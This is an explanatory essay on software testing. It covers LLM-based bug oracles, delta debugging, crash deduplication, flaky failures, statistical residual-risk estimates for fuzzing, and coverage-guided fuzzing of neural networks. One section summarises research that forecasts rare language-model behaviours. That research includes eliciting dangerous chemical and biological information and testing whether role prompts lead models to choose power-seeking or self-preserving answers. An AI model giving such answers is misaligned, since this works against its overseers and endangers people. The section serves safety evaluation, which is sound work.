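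In one test, the program stored the same fact twice in a LlamaIndex database that should keep only one copy. The program raised no exception, but a probe found two copies. The documentation was ambiguous, so the agent read the source code and found that LlamaIndex stored facts as lists but checked for duplicates using tuples, another Python data type. Python never treats a list and a tuple as equal, so the check never found a duplicate. The agent ran code to confirm this and concluded that it was a bug, since the programmer had clearly tried to prevent duplicates. LlamaIndex's developers fixed it.

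LogicHunter's agent can search the source code and documentation and run experiments, and it must investigate for several rounds before giving a verdict. It must put each failure into one of six categories. Three count as bugs: faults in the code, behaviour that contradicts the documentation, and damage to data. The other three are incorrect use of the library, confusing design, and poor handling of inputs for which the library defines no behaviour. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four separate sessions of the agent all classify the failure as a bug.

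To measure accuracy, two developers classified 1,000 failures by hand and found only 28 real bugs. With so few bugs, even if the judge wrongly flags only 4% of the other 972 failures, it produces about 39 false alarms, more than the number of bugs. The table shows approximate results, calculated from the average rates over five runs.

| Oracle | Bugs found (of 28) | False alarms (of 972) |
|---|---|---|
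| Every failure counts as a bug | 28 | 972 |
| Filter for errors in the test code | 28 | 453 |
| GPT-5-mini without tools | 26–27 | 187 |
| GPT-5.2 without tools | 17 | 41 |
| Agentic Oracle, using GPT-5-mini | 20 | 2 |

The Agentic Oracle found 72% of the bugs (its recall), and 91% of its alarms were real bugs (its precision). The models without tools had a precision of 12–29%. When the Agentic Oracle was tested without the requirement that four sessions agree, its precision fell to 67%, but its recall rose to 86%.

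The sample contained only 28 bugs, and the developers classified the failures using the same six categories as the agent, so the results partly depend on how those categories define a bug. The 72% also leaves out bugs that no probe detected, because LogicHunter discards passing tests. On a separate set of 31 bugs that developers had already fixed, the agent found only 61%, fewer than the models without tools. Long and colleagues explain that the agent needs firm evidence, and that some of these bugs were hard to reproduce because they involved external services or several steps.

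Still, LogicHunter found 40 new bugs in the three libraries. Developers have confirmed 30 of them and fixed 26. Thirty-two of the 40 bugs raised no unexpected exception, so a crash oracle would have missed them.

### Shrinking a failing input

A fuzzer's failing input may be thousands of characters long, although only a few matter. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes ddmin, an algorithm that removes the rest automatically. The general method is called delta debugging.

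Suppose that an eight-line file crashes a program, but only if lines 1, 7 and 8 are all present. The algorithm doesn't know this and proceeds as follows:

1. It tests each half of the file, lines 1–4 and lines 5–8. Neither causes the crash.
2. It divides the file into quarters and tests each one, again without a crash. It then tests the whole file minus one quarter. Without lines 1–2 the crash disappears, but without lines 3–4 it still happens, so ddmin deletes lines 3–4.
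3. It continues with the other quarters and finds that it can also delete lines 5–6. Lines 1, 2, 7 and 8 remain.
4. Neither half of the remaining file causes the crash, so it moves on to single lines. No line causes the crash alone, but the crash still happens without line 2, so ddmin deletes line 2.
5. It tries removing each of lines 1, 7 and 8. The crash disappears every time, so it stops.

This takes 17 different tests. (Zeller counts 19, but two of them repeat earlier ones.) Testing every possible selection of lines would take 254.

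The result is "1-minimal", which means removing any single line makes the failure disappear. It may not be the smallest possible input. If the file contains an unnecessary pair of brackets, removing only one may cause a syntax error before the program reaches the bug, so ddmin may keep both.

For an input with n parts, ddmin needs n² + 3n tests in the worst case, or about a million for 1,000 lines. In the best case, it works like a binary search and needs about 20 for the same input. In one of Zeller's experiments, ddmin took 24 tests to reduce a million random characters to the single character that crashed a plotting program. In another, it reduced an input for the program flex to 2,122 characters within 494 tests, but needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character.

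Zeller also tried ddmin on a bug in the Mozilla browser, which crashed when a user printed a certain web page. ddmin reduced a recording of 95 user actions to three that still caused the crash: opening the print dialog, then pressing and releasing the mouse button on "Print". It also cut the page from 896 lines to one, and then to the tag `<SELECT>`.

The same procedure works on changes to a program. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) had a new version of the debugger GDB that failed where the old one had worked. They divided the differences between the versions into 8,721 small changes, and ddmin found the one responsible in 470 tests. Most combinations of changes gave no clear result because the changes didn't fit together. When Cleve and Zeller grouped changes to the same function, ddmin needed only 97 tests.

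Newer tools such as C-Reduce use ddmin as a component but also account for the input's structure. ProbDD, a faster variant of ddmin, uses a probabilistic model to choose what to remove. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024), it needs considerably fewer tests than ddmin.

If any crash counts, the shrunken input may trigger a different bug from the original, because ddmin keeps any smaller input that crashes the program. Shrinking an input therefore needs a more specific oracle than finding it did. Zeller noticed this when shrinking random inputs for nroff, a Unix program that formats documents. Eight of them shrank to two characters. When he required the crash to have the same backtrace, which is the list of functions that were running when the program crashed, the same inputs shrank only to 54–61 characters.

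### Grouping duplicates

A campaign usually triggers the same bug many times, so testers try to group the failures before investigating them, often by comparing backtraces. A tool computes a short code, called a stack hash, from the last few functions in each backtrace and treats crashes with the same code as duplicates.

Klees and colleagues show how hashing can overcount or undercount bugs. Suppose that a function, `format`, damages a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. If two different functions call `format`, hashing the last five functions produces two hashes for this one bug. Hashing only the last two, `prepare` and `output`, gives two bugs the same hash if another faulty function also passes damaged text to `prepare`. Some tools therefore compute both a coarse and a fine hash, as Manès and colleagues describe.

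Timing makes this harder in firmware, the software built into devices, which often has to interrupt what it is doing to respond to hardware. If an interrupt comes slightly later, the program may have entered another function before it crashes, and the same bug gets a new hash. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes such a case. It also describes two different bugs that corrupt the same variable, which a tool can mistake for one bug. *GPTrace* (2025) uses a language model to turn crash data into lists of numbers and groups crashes whose numbers are similar, so a small difference between backtraces matters less.

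AFL instead uses coverage, counting a crash as unique if the run took an edge that no earlier crash took, or skipped one that all earlier crashes took. This greatly exaggerates the number of bugs. Klees and colleagues fuzzed cxxfilt, a tool that makes the names in compiled C++ programs readable, with AFL and AFLFast and got 57,142 "unique" crashes. They then built 812 later versions of cxxfilt and ran every crashing input on each, counting two inputs as the same bug if the same fix stopped both from crashing. All but about a hundred of the inputs were traced to nine bugs.

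The total somewhat overstates AFL's overcounting, because it combines many separate runs and AFL only removes duplicates within a run. But even within a run, a single bug could account for hundreds of "unique" crashes. Stack hashing did much better, producing 595 hashes for the nine bugs, but about 16% of the hashes belonged to more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with inputs for other bugs, so a tester who kept one input per hash could have discarded both and missed the bug.

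Crash counts can therefore make one fuzzer look better than another when it isn't. In this experiment, AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schloegel and colleagues found a clearer case on three of MemLock's targets, where MemLock had many more "unique" crashes than AFL but found three bugs to AFL's four.

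Schloegel and colleagues recommend counting actual bugs, running each fuzzer at least ten times, and reporting uncertainty. They reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 63% used no statistical test. Another 15% used a common test with five or fewer runs, which may be too few. With three runs per fuzzer, that test can't give a significant result at the usual 5% level, even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other.

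Counting CVEs, the public identifiers for security vulnerabilities, isn't a reliable alternative. Of 339 CVEs that the reviewers checked, only 43% were valid and had been fixed or acknowledged by maintainers. Another 26% were not yet public, so some of those may be valid. In one case, six CVEs referred to the same bug.

### Failures that occur only sometimes

Failures are harder to recognise, reproduce and sort if the same input fails in some runs but not in others. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 2% of runs with a certain instruction. A developer who tries the instruction ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the bug report.

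If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 149. More generally, a failure with a small probability p per run needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Even then, a tester who has seen the failure once knows little about how common it is, so they should report such a failure as a rate with an interval. If the agent fails in three of 149 runs, the estimated rate is 2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 5.8%. The developer then knows roughly how many runs it takes to see the failure, and that a few successful runs after a change don't prove that the change fixed it. The report should also give the model version, sampling settings and starting state, since the rate may differ under other conditions.

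When estimating how often an input fails, the tester should count only new runs, not the run in which the fuzzer found the failure. A fuzzer may try thousands of inputs once each and report only those that failed, so every reported input has failed in its only run so far. If a language model judges the outputs, its verdicts can vary too. The tester can check this by having the model judge a saved output several times.

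Ordinary ddmin tests each shortened input only once, so if a failure occurs in 2% of runs, it would almost always treat the removed part as essential. In the eight-line example, if the failure rate stays at 2%, each of the 17 tests may need up to 149 runs, or 2,533 in total. Even 149 runs have only a 95% chance of showing the failure when a shortened input can still trigger it. Since ddmin has to detect three such inputs, it misses at least one about 14% of the time.

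Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted delta debugging to failures that occur on only some runs of the same test. They tested a program that assigns elevators to passengers, a small wheeled robot, and a robot arm controlled by an AI model, all in simulation. The elevator program makes random choices while searching for a good assignment, the wheeled robot's simulator varies slightly in timing, and the AI model generates each movement starting from random noise.

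Their method first runs the original input repeatedly and sorts the failures into groups, because the same input can fail in different ways. By default, it picks the largest group as the failure to preserve. It then runs each shortened input 30 times and accepts it if two conditions are met. The failure must occur at least about as often as before. If the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, for example, the shortened input must fail in at least 12. A statistical test must also find no significant difference between the measured characteristics of the old and new failures. With only a few failures to compare, the test may miss a real difference.

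Thirty runs are enough to catch fairly common failures, but a failure that occurs in 2% of runs has a 55% chance of not appearing in any of them. Even 30 runs can be slow. Simulating a full day of elevator traffic takes up to six minutes, so repeating the full input 30 times can take about three hours.

A faster version therefore tests each shortened input only once at first. If the input fails in the expected way, the algorithm accepts it provisionally and continues shrinking. If it doesn't, the algorithm runs it 30 times before rejecting it. The algorithm also saves earlier inputs so that it can return to one if a provisional result turns out to be wrong. The final input still gets the full 30 runs. Valle and colleagues report that this approach saves a lot of time.

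They also found that the shortened inputs often failed more reliably than the originals. If the robot leaves its track at a particular corner, a test that starts just before that corner gives it fewer chances to drift off course on the way there. Some of the improvement may also come from the acceptance rule, which rejects inputs that fail much less often but keeps those that fail more often. A shortened input that fails in most runs is convenient for a developer, but the tester still has to measure separately how often the original input causes the failure.

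## What a campaign that finds nothing shows

A tester can put an upper limit on the failure rate even after seeing no failures. Suppose a fuzzer generates each input independently and in the same random way, and the target fails on a fraction p of such inputs. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, this chance is about 5%, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or 0.0498. If all n runs pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, which for a million runs is three failures per million.

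"95% confidence" means that testers who follow this rule will set the bound too low in at most 5% of campaigns. Even if the bound is correct, a program that runs a billion times a day could fail 3,000 times a day without exceeding three in a million. A tester who wants a bound of one in a billion needs three billion passes.

The calculation uses only whether each run passed, so the bound is the same whether the fuzzer stopped reaching new code on the first day or was still reaching it when the campaign ended.

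### Branches as species

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how long the fuzzer should run or how much risk was acceptable. Each security researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how much they have missed when they collect insects in a rainforest. It treats each test input as an insect and the branches or paths the input runs as its species. The discovery probability is then the chance that the next input reaches a branch or path not yet covered.

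The Good–Turing estimator puts the probability that the next run reaches a new branch at f₁/n, where n is the number of runs so far and f₁ is the number of singletons, which are branches that exactly one run has reached. After 1,000,000 runs with 20 singletons, the estimate is 0.00002, or one new branch every 50,000 runs.

To see why this works, imagine removing one run from the record and asking whether it reached anything that the other 999,999 didn't. It did only if it reached a singleton. If 20 of the million runs did so, about 20 in the next million should reach something new as well. (This assumes that the 20 singletons come from 20 different runs.)

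Böhme ran AFL for a week on the image library libjpeg-turbo, counting paths instead of branches. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs there were 447 singletons, so the estimated discovery probability was about seven in a million and the expected wait for a new path was a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs there were 95 singletons, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. AFL displays the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, so someone relying on it would have thought discovery was speeding up.

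Testers usually care more about residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a failure not yet seen. A failure can occur on a path the fuzzer has already covered, so Böhme defines a species as a path plus whether the run crashed. The first crash then counts as a new species, even on a covered path. If nothing has crashed, this definition leaves f₁ unchanged, so f₁/n estimates the chance of a new path or a first crash, which is at least as high as the chance of a first crash alone.

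The chance of a crash can be higher than the Good–Turing estimate. If a program has two branches and each has run half a million times, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, but the program may still crash on one input in ten million. If the runs are independent, the 3/n bound is also often lower than the Good–Turing estimate. In the example with 20 singletons, the bound is three in a million and the estimate is 20 in a million. Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it estimates how often the fuzzer still reaches untested code.

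An older objection is that nobody can extrapolate from tested to untested software. John Rushby argued in the 1990s that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load, whereas software can behave completely differently on two almost identical inputs. Böhme replies that these estimators don't assume smoothness, only that a fuzzer that still encounters many rare species has probably missed others. A critic can easily write a program with one extremely unlikely branch, but Böhme answers that typical programs don't look like that. Such a branch hardly affects a frequency estimate, since the fuzzer would almost never reach it, but it matters a great deal if somebody else can reach it on purpose.

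### What the estimate leaves out

Böhme's bound covers only failures that the oracle recognises. An input might give an attacker administrator rights, but if nothing in the test checks for this, the run counts as a pass. The bound also covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If an Android app fails when the phone reports a low battery, and the fuzzer can't send that signal, even many passing runs are not evidence that the bug is absent.

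The runs must also be independent, so a program that remembers earlier inputs doesn't fit the model. Böhme therefore suggests restoring the whole machine to a saved state before each test. Random behaviour is acceptable if the odds stay the same, as in a program that fails on one in ten runs of the same input.

### Adaptive bias

A greybox fuzzer generates different inputs as its corpus grows, so a bug it was very unlikely to find at the start can become likely later. This causes an error, called adaptive bias, in estimates that assume a fixed distribution of inputs.

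The toy program that crashes on `bad!` gives an idea of how far off the 3/n rule can be. Suppose a fuzzer changes one byte at a time and, after a million runs on a large corpus without a crash, finds and saves `bad?`. The rule gives an upper bound of three failures in a million runs. But each time the fuzzer mutates `bad?`, the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,024, more than 300 times that bound.

The Good–Turing estimate can be too low for a similar reason. When a greybox fuzzer reaches a rare branch, it saves the input and may make thousands of mutated copies, many of which reach the branch again. The branch soon stops being a singleton, so f₁ falls even if the fuzzer has barely explored the code behind the branch.

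Sudden jumps in coverage are also hard to predict. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted that coverage would rise to 71.7% over the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

Böhme nevertheless found the estimates reasonably accurate in AFL campaigns on six programs, and expected the bias to shrink as discoveries became rarer. But Böhme and Liyanage later reported in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. Liyanage points out in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (2021) that overestimating the risk is safer, because it only leads to extra testing.

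Böhme and Liyanage propose two kinds of replacement. The Reset estimator counts singletons only in the runs since the fuzzer added a recent seed, for example the last one. The corpus doesn't change until the next addition, so until then the fuzzer behaves like a black-box one. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each seed, based on the runs that mutated it, then averages these estimates, giving more weight to seeds the fuzzer is more likely to pick next.

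### Counting runs instead of branches

The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high, because a single run may reach hundreds of new branches. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example where the hundredth run is the first to enter a part of the program with paths about 1,000 blocks long. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n rises from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. When a run can reach several branches, f₁/n estimates the coverage rate, the average number of new branches per run.

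In a method presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, Lee and Böhme count the runs that contain at least one singleton. In the example, this number rises only from two to three, so the estimate is 0.03. The idea comes from the statisticians Ma and Chao, who were inspired by a form of Chinese poetry in which certain characters tend to appear together.

Recording the coverage of every run would take too much memory, so the method stores only groups of singletons that appeared in the same run. When a second run reaches a branch, the method removes that branch from its group. The estimate is the number of non-empty groups divided by n. The method also ignores blocks that add no information because they always run together with others. This removes 43% of blocks on average.

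Lee and Böhme tested this on eight programs from FuzzBench, a standard collection for comparing fuzzers. They switched off AFL++'s coverage feedback and ran 20 campaigns per program. To measure the true discovery probability after n runs, they did n more runs and counted how many reached new code. One 24-hour campaign on the font library FreeType produced 425 singletons in 59 groups, and 58 of the next n runs reached new code. The method did worse on the image library libpng, where after six hours both it and Good–Turing predicted nine discoveries but there was only one.

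Across the eight programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. This can greatly affect when a tester stops. On the database SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after an average of 6.4 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and Good–Turing's took almost six hours.

Both methods still greatly overestimate the risk of failure, since most newly reached code doesn't contain a bug. On four programs with bugs that black-box fuzzing could find within a day, the new method's average error was between 39 and 348 times the true residual risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good–Turing. The figures for the individual programs show a three- to twentyfold improvement, although Lee and Böhme describe it as one to two orders of magnitude.

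They also tested greybox fuzzing, where the 3/n rule doesn't apply. The Reset estimator was too low on all eight programs, typically by a factor of about 2,600. Mean Local was typically about 70 times too high, or about 33 times when it counted groups instead of singletons. The group-based version was off by a factor of only two on SQLite but 600 on the compression library zlib. This is partly because Mean Local assigns a high default value to seeds that the fuzzer hasn't yet mutated, and a greybox fuzzer keeps adding such seeds. For greybox campaigns, the best of these estimates is usually cautious, because it overstates the risk, but it isn't precise.

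### How much code is left

Another way to decide when to stop is to predict how much new code further fuzzing would reach. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) take short stretches of a greybox campaign, during which the fuzzer's behaviour changes relatively little, and shuffle the coverage records within each. A shuffled stretch resembles a black-box campaign, so the usual estimators work better on it. On logarithmic axes, the estimated coverage rates lie roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to predict later rates. On four of five programs, their predictions had an error at least ten times smaller than an earlier method's.

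The total that a fuzzer could ever reach is harder to estimate. A common formula estimates the number of missing species (here, paths) as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, f₁ was 95 and f₂ was 42 after 24 hours, which gives about 107 missing paths, but AFL found roughly 300 more by the end of the week.

Liyanage's doctoral thesis of 2023 suggests waiting until f₁ equals f₂, when adaptive bias should be small. If all branches are equally likely and the average branch has occurred λ times, the numbers of branches seen zero, one and two times are roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The numbers seen once and twice are equal when λ is 2, and by then there are half as many unseen branches as singletons. From that point on, the number of singletons is an upper limit on the number of unseen branches. But the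 proof covers only this uniform case, and real branches differ enormously in how often they run.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to test the rule in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, a registered report, which sets out a study's design before the results are in. They will run AFL++ with and without coverage feedback on real programs and check whether the two estimates of reachable code agree once f₁ equals f₂. They will also generate ten parsers, programs that analyse structured text, with a known amount of reachable code, because the two estimates could agree and still be wrong. They will compare 12 estimators and plan to run 30 week-long campaigns per program, with up to another week for campaigns that haven't reached the stopping point.

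Even an accurate estimate of reachable code wouldn't measure residual risk directly, because code that has already run can still contain bugs, as happened with FFmpeg.

### From a thousand queries to a deployment

Developers often test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it to answer billions a day. Even if a thousand test queries all pass, the result only supports an upper bound of three failures per thousand queries.

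In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that gets such an answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look harmless in a single try, but it is riskier than one that never does.

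Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose that the ten worst of 1,000 queries have elicitation probabilities (p) of at least 0.0001, and the worst one has a probability of 0.01. From the first value to the second, −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. The forecast assumes that it halves again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a −ln p of 2.3, or a probability of 0.1, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of about 0.32. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values, plotting −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, predicts such a line for many distributions, but not all.

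Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

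Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

A behaviour can also be likely to occur across many queries even if it is unlikely on each one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. When they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

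They also tested whether instructions that give a model a role, such as medical assistant, could lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. But developers most need a forecast when no probability exceeded 0.5 during the evaluation, and in those cases the error was 0.14, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

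The forecasts depend on only ten points, so an unusual sample can shift them considerably. The experiments also extrapolated less than a thousandfold in most settings and never more than a few thousandfold, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking would have taken more queries than they could run.

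Extreme value theory has had mixed results on ordinary software. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Olivas and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict whether further fuzzing of Java libraries would reveal larger information leaks than those already found. The theory's predictions were better than those of simpler statistical methods in 14.3% of cases and equally good in 64.2%.

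### Fuzzers, users and attackers

The chance of triggering a bug can vary greatly depending on who chooses the inputs. A fuzzer that mutates small video files will probably never produce the frame with 65,536 slices that crashes FFmpeg, and neither will an ordinary user, but an attacker who knows about the bug can send one every time. Five million independent passes would put an upper bound of six in ten million on the failure rate. That bound could be correct for the fuzzer's inputs, but it would not limit how often the attacker could cause a crash.

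Users can also trigger bugs that a fuzzer rarely triggers. If a booking program fails on 29 February, a fuzzer that mostly generates invalid dates may miss the bug, but every customer who books for that day will hit it. To estimate failures per use, the tester must sample from real use. Böhme's framework allows this, and Jones and colleagues suggest collecting queries from past use or a small trial release. Even then, the sample may become outdated as people find new uses for a model.

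Attackers are harder to represent with a sample because they look for the worst input. Böhme argues that the estimate can apply to an attacker who has a similar or weaker fuzzer and no more resources than the tester. It doesn't cover an attacker who finds a bug by reading the code, as Claude Mythos Preview did with FFmpeg. Real attackers can also adapt their queries to the model's replies, which the simulated attackers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues don't do.

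All of these estimates assume that the target stays the same. Reset and Mean Local correct for changes in the fuzzer's inputs, but not for changes in the program. After an update, earlier passes count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one, so the bound becomes looser. If the target changes with use, even the passes within a single campaign may come from slightly different systems.

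## Fuzzing trained models whose weights are fixed

A trained neural network with fixed weights is the AI system most like an ordinary program. If a tester runs an image classifier on their own machine, one photo can't affect the answer to the next, and the same photo nearly always gets the same answer. But the tester still needs a way to steer the fuzzer and recognise failures, and the methods that work for ordinary programs are hard to apply to neural networks.

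### Why code coverage doesn't help

AFL keeps an input if it reaches new code. A neural network mostly multiplies its input by tables of weights, one layer after another. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that the branches in this code depend mainly on the size of the tables, so a network often runs the same lines for a photo of a cat as for a photo of a truck. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks for tasks such as reading digits, steering cars and detecting malware, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run all of the code in each network.

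Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit in the network that multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and in many networks outputs zero if the sum is negative. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, T is the set of test inputs, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all" instead of "for at least one", but the text makes clear that one input is enough.)

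For example, a network might have three neurons and two inputs, the brightness of the left and right halves of an image, each from 0 to 1. Neuron A computes left minus right, B computes right minus left, and C computes left plus right minus 1. Each neuron outputs zero if its result is negative.

| Image (left, right) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
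| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0, the first image gives a coverage of 1/3, the second raises it to 2/3 and the third to 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, the same three images reach 2/3, because B never gets above 0.4. If the network gives a wrong answer only when the left half has a brightness between 0.3 and 0.4, these images don't reveal the error, even though they cover every neuron at a threshold of 0.

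Later measures are harder to satisfy. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines some of them, including k-multisection coverage. This measure divides the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below that range.

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a measure that works for any type of network and is harder to max out. They cite a finding that 25 random images of digits activated almost every neuron in one classifier. TensorFuzz therefore treats the outputs of many neurons as a single point in space, finds the nearest point from an earlier input, and keeps the new input if the distance is greater than a limit L. In the tiny network, the first image gives the point (0.7, 0, 0). An image with brightnesses 0.8 and 0.15 gives (0.65, 0, 0), only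 0.05 away, so with L = 0.3 the fuzzer discards it. The second image in the table gives (0, 0.4, 0), which is about 0.81 away, so the fuzzer keeps it. In real networks, Odena and Goodfellow often got good results using the outputs of the last layer or the one before it. The user has to choose L by trial and error.

### DeepXplore, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

DeepXplore looks for inputs on which similar networks disagree, so it uses differential testing as its oracle. Pei and colleagues gave it three networks for each task. It starts from a photo that all three classify as, say, a car. It then picks one network at random and changes the photo to make that network less confident that it shows a car, while keeping the other two confident. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. It does this by increasing

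Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x)

where Fⱼ(x) is the chosen network's confidence in "car", the sum adds up the confidence of the other networks, fₙ(x) is the output of the inactive neuron, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. DeepXplore calculates how each pixel affects this total and changes the pixels accordingly, so it is a white-box method and leaves much less to chance than AFL does.

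Unrestricted changes could turn the photo into nonsense, so Pei and colleagues only let DeepXplore brighten or darken the whole image, cover one rectangle of it, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. With Android malware, DeepXplore could only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app would keep working.

From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. In one, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. Disagreements are harder to find when the networks are nearly identical. DeepXplore took an average of 257 steps to find one between two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by 10,000 images, and 616 steps when they differed by 100. When they differed by a single image, it found none in 1,000 steps.

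Pei and colleagues also switched the neuron coverage goal on and off in three experiments with digits. Switching it on raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. They still considered the goal useful because it made the inputs more "diverse", but they measured diversity as the average distance between each new image and its seed. That distance shows how much DeepXplore changed the images, not how much the new images differed from each other.

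TensorFuzz works more like AFL. It adds random noise to images, or randomly deletes, inserts and replaces characters in text, and the user writes the rule for what counts as a failure. Odena and Goodfellow tried three such rules:

- **Invalid numbers.** They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless calculation that could produce "not a number", the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero. No image in the dataset triggered it. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random search never did, with 100,000 samples per run.
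- **Rounding.** They stored a classifier's numbers with 16 bits instead of 32, which saves memory. Both versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. By changing each pixel by at most 0.4, TensorFuzz found a disagreement near about 70% of the images it tried. Random search found no new ones.
- **Unwanted words.** They trained a small language model on Shakespeare and looked for opening text that would make it produce words from a blacklist of ten. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got six of the words and random search got one.

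These results favour feedback, but the first flaw was planted and the last comparison had only one run of each method.

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) does more to keep images recognisable over many rounds of mutation. It changes images in eight ways. It can shift, scale, shear or rotate an image only once, because repeating these changes quickly makes the image meaningless. It can change contrast, brightness, blur or noise repeatedly, within limits. If only a few pixels have changed, they can take any value. Otherwise, no pixel can change by more than a fixed amount. The oracle is a metamorphic relation, which requires the model to give the changed image the same label as the original.

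Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on seven image classifiers, for 24 hours with each of six coverage measures. Neuron coverage led to the fewest errors, 19,500 in total. On one network it led to none, because after 24 batches of images the fuzzer found no new coverage and stopped adding to its corpus. It could then only make single changes to images it already had, which weren't enough to fool the network. K-multisection coverage rose the most during fuzzing, from 29% to 76% on average, but led to the second-fewest errors. The measure that led to the most errors, 54,200, rose only from 28% to 32%.

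Like AFL's counts of "unique" crashes, these totals can overstate the number of distinct problems. DeepHunter started from at most 1,000 images per network, so many of the errors must be variations on the same image. Testers can count bugs in ordinary software by checking which crashes each fix stops, but a neural network usually has no separate line of code to fix for each error. The error counts also don't include a run without coverage feedback for comparison, so they can't show how much any of the six measures helped.

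### The case against neuron coverage

DeepXplore searches for disagreements and for new coverage at the same time, so its success may come entirely from the first search. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this argument about coverage-based testing in general. Images altered to fool a network turned up throughout the space that the coverage measures divide into sections, while natural images were very sparse there. A tool that looks for fooling images will therefore find them whether or not it increases coverage. Another group's paper, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports the result stated in its title.

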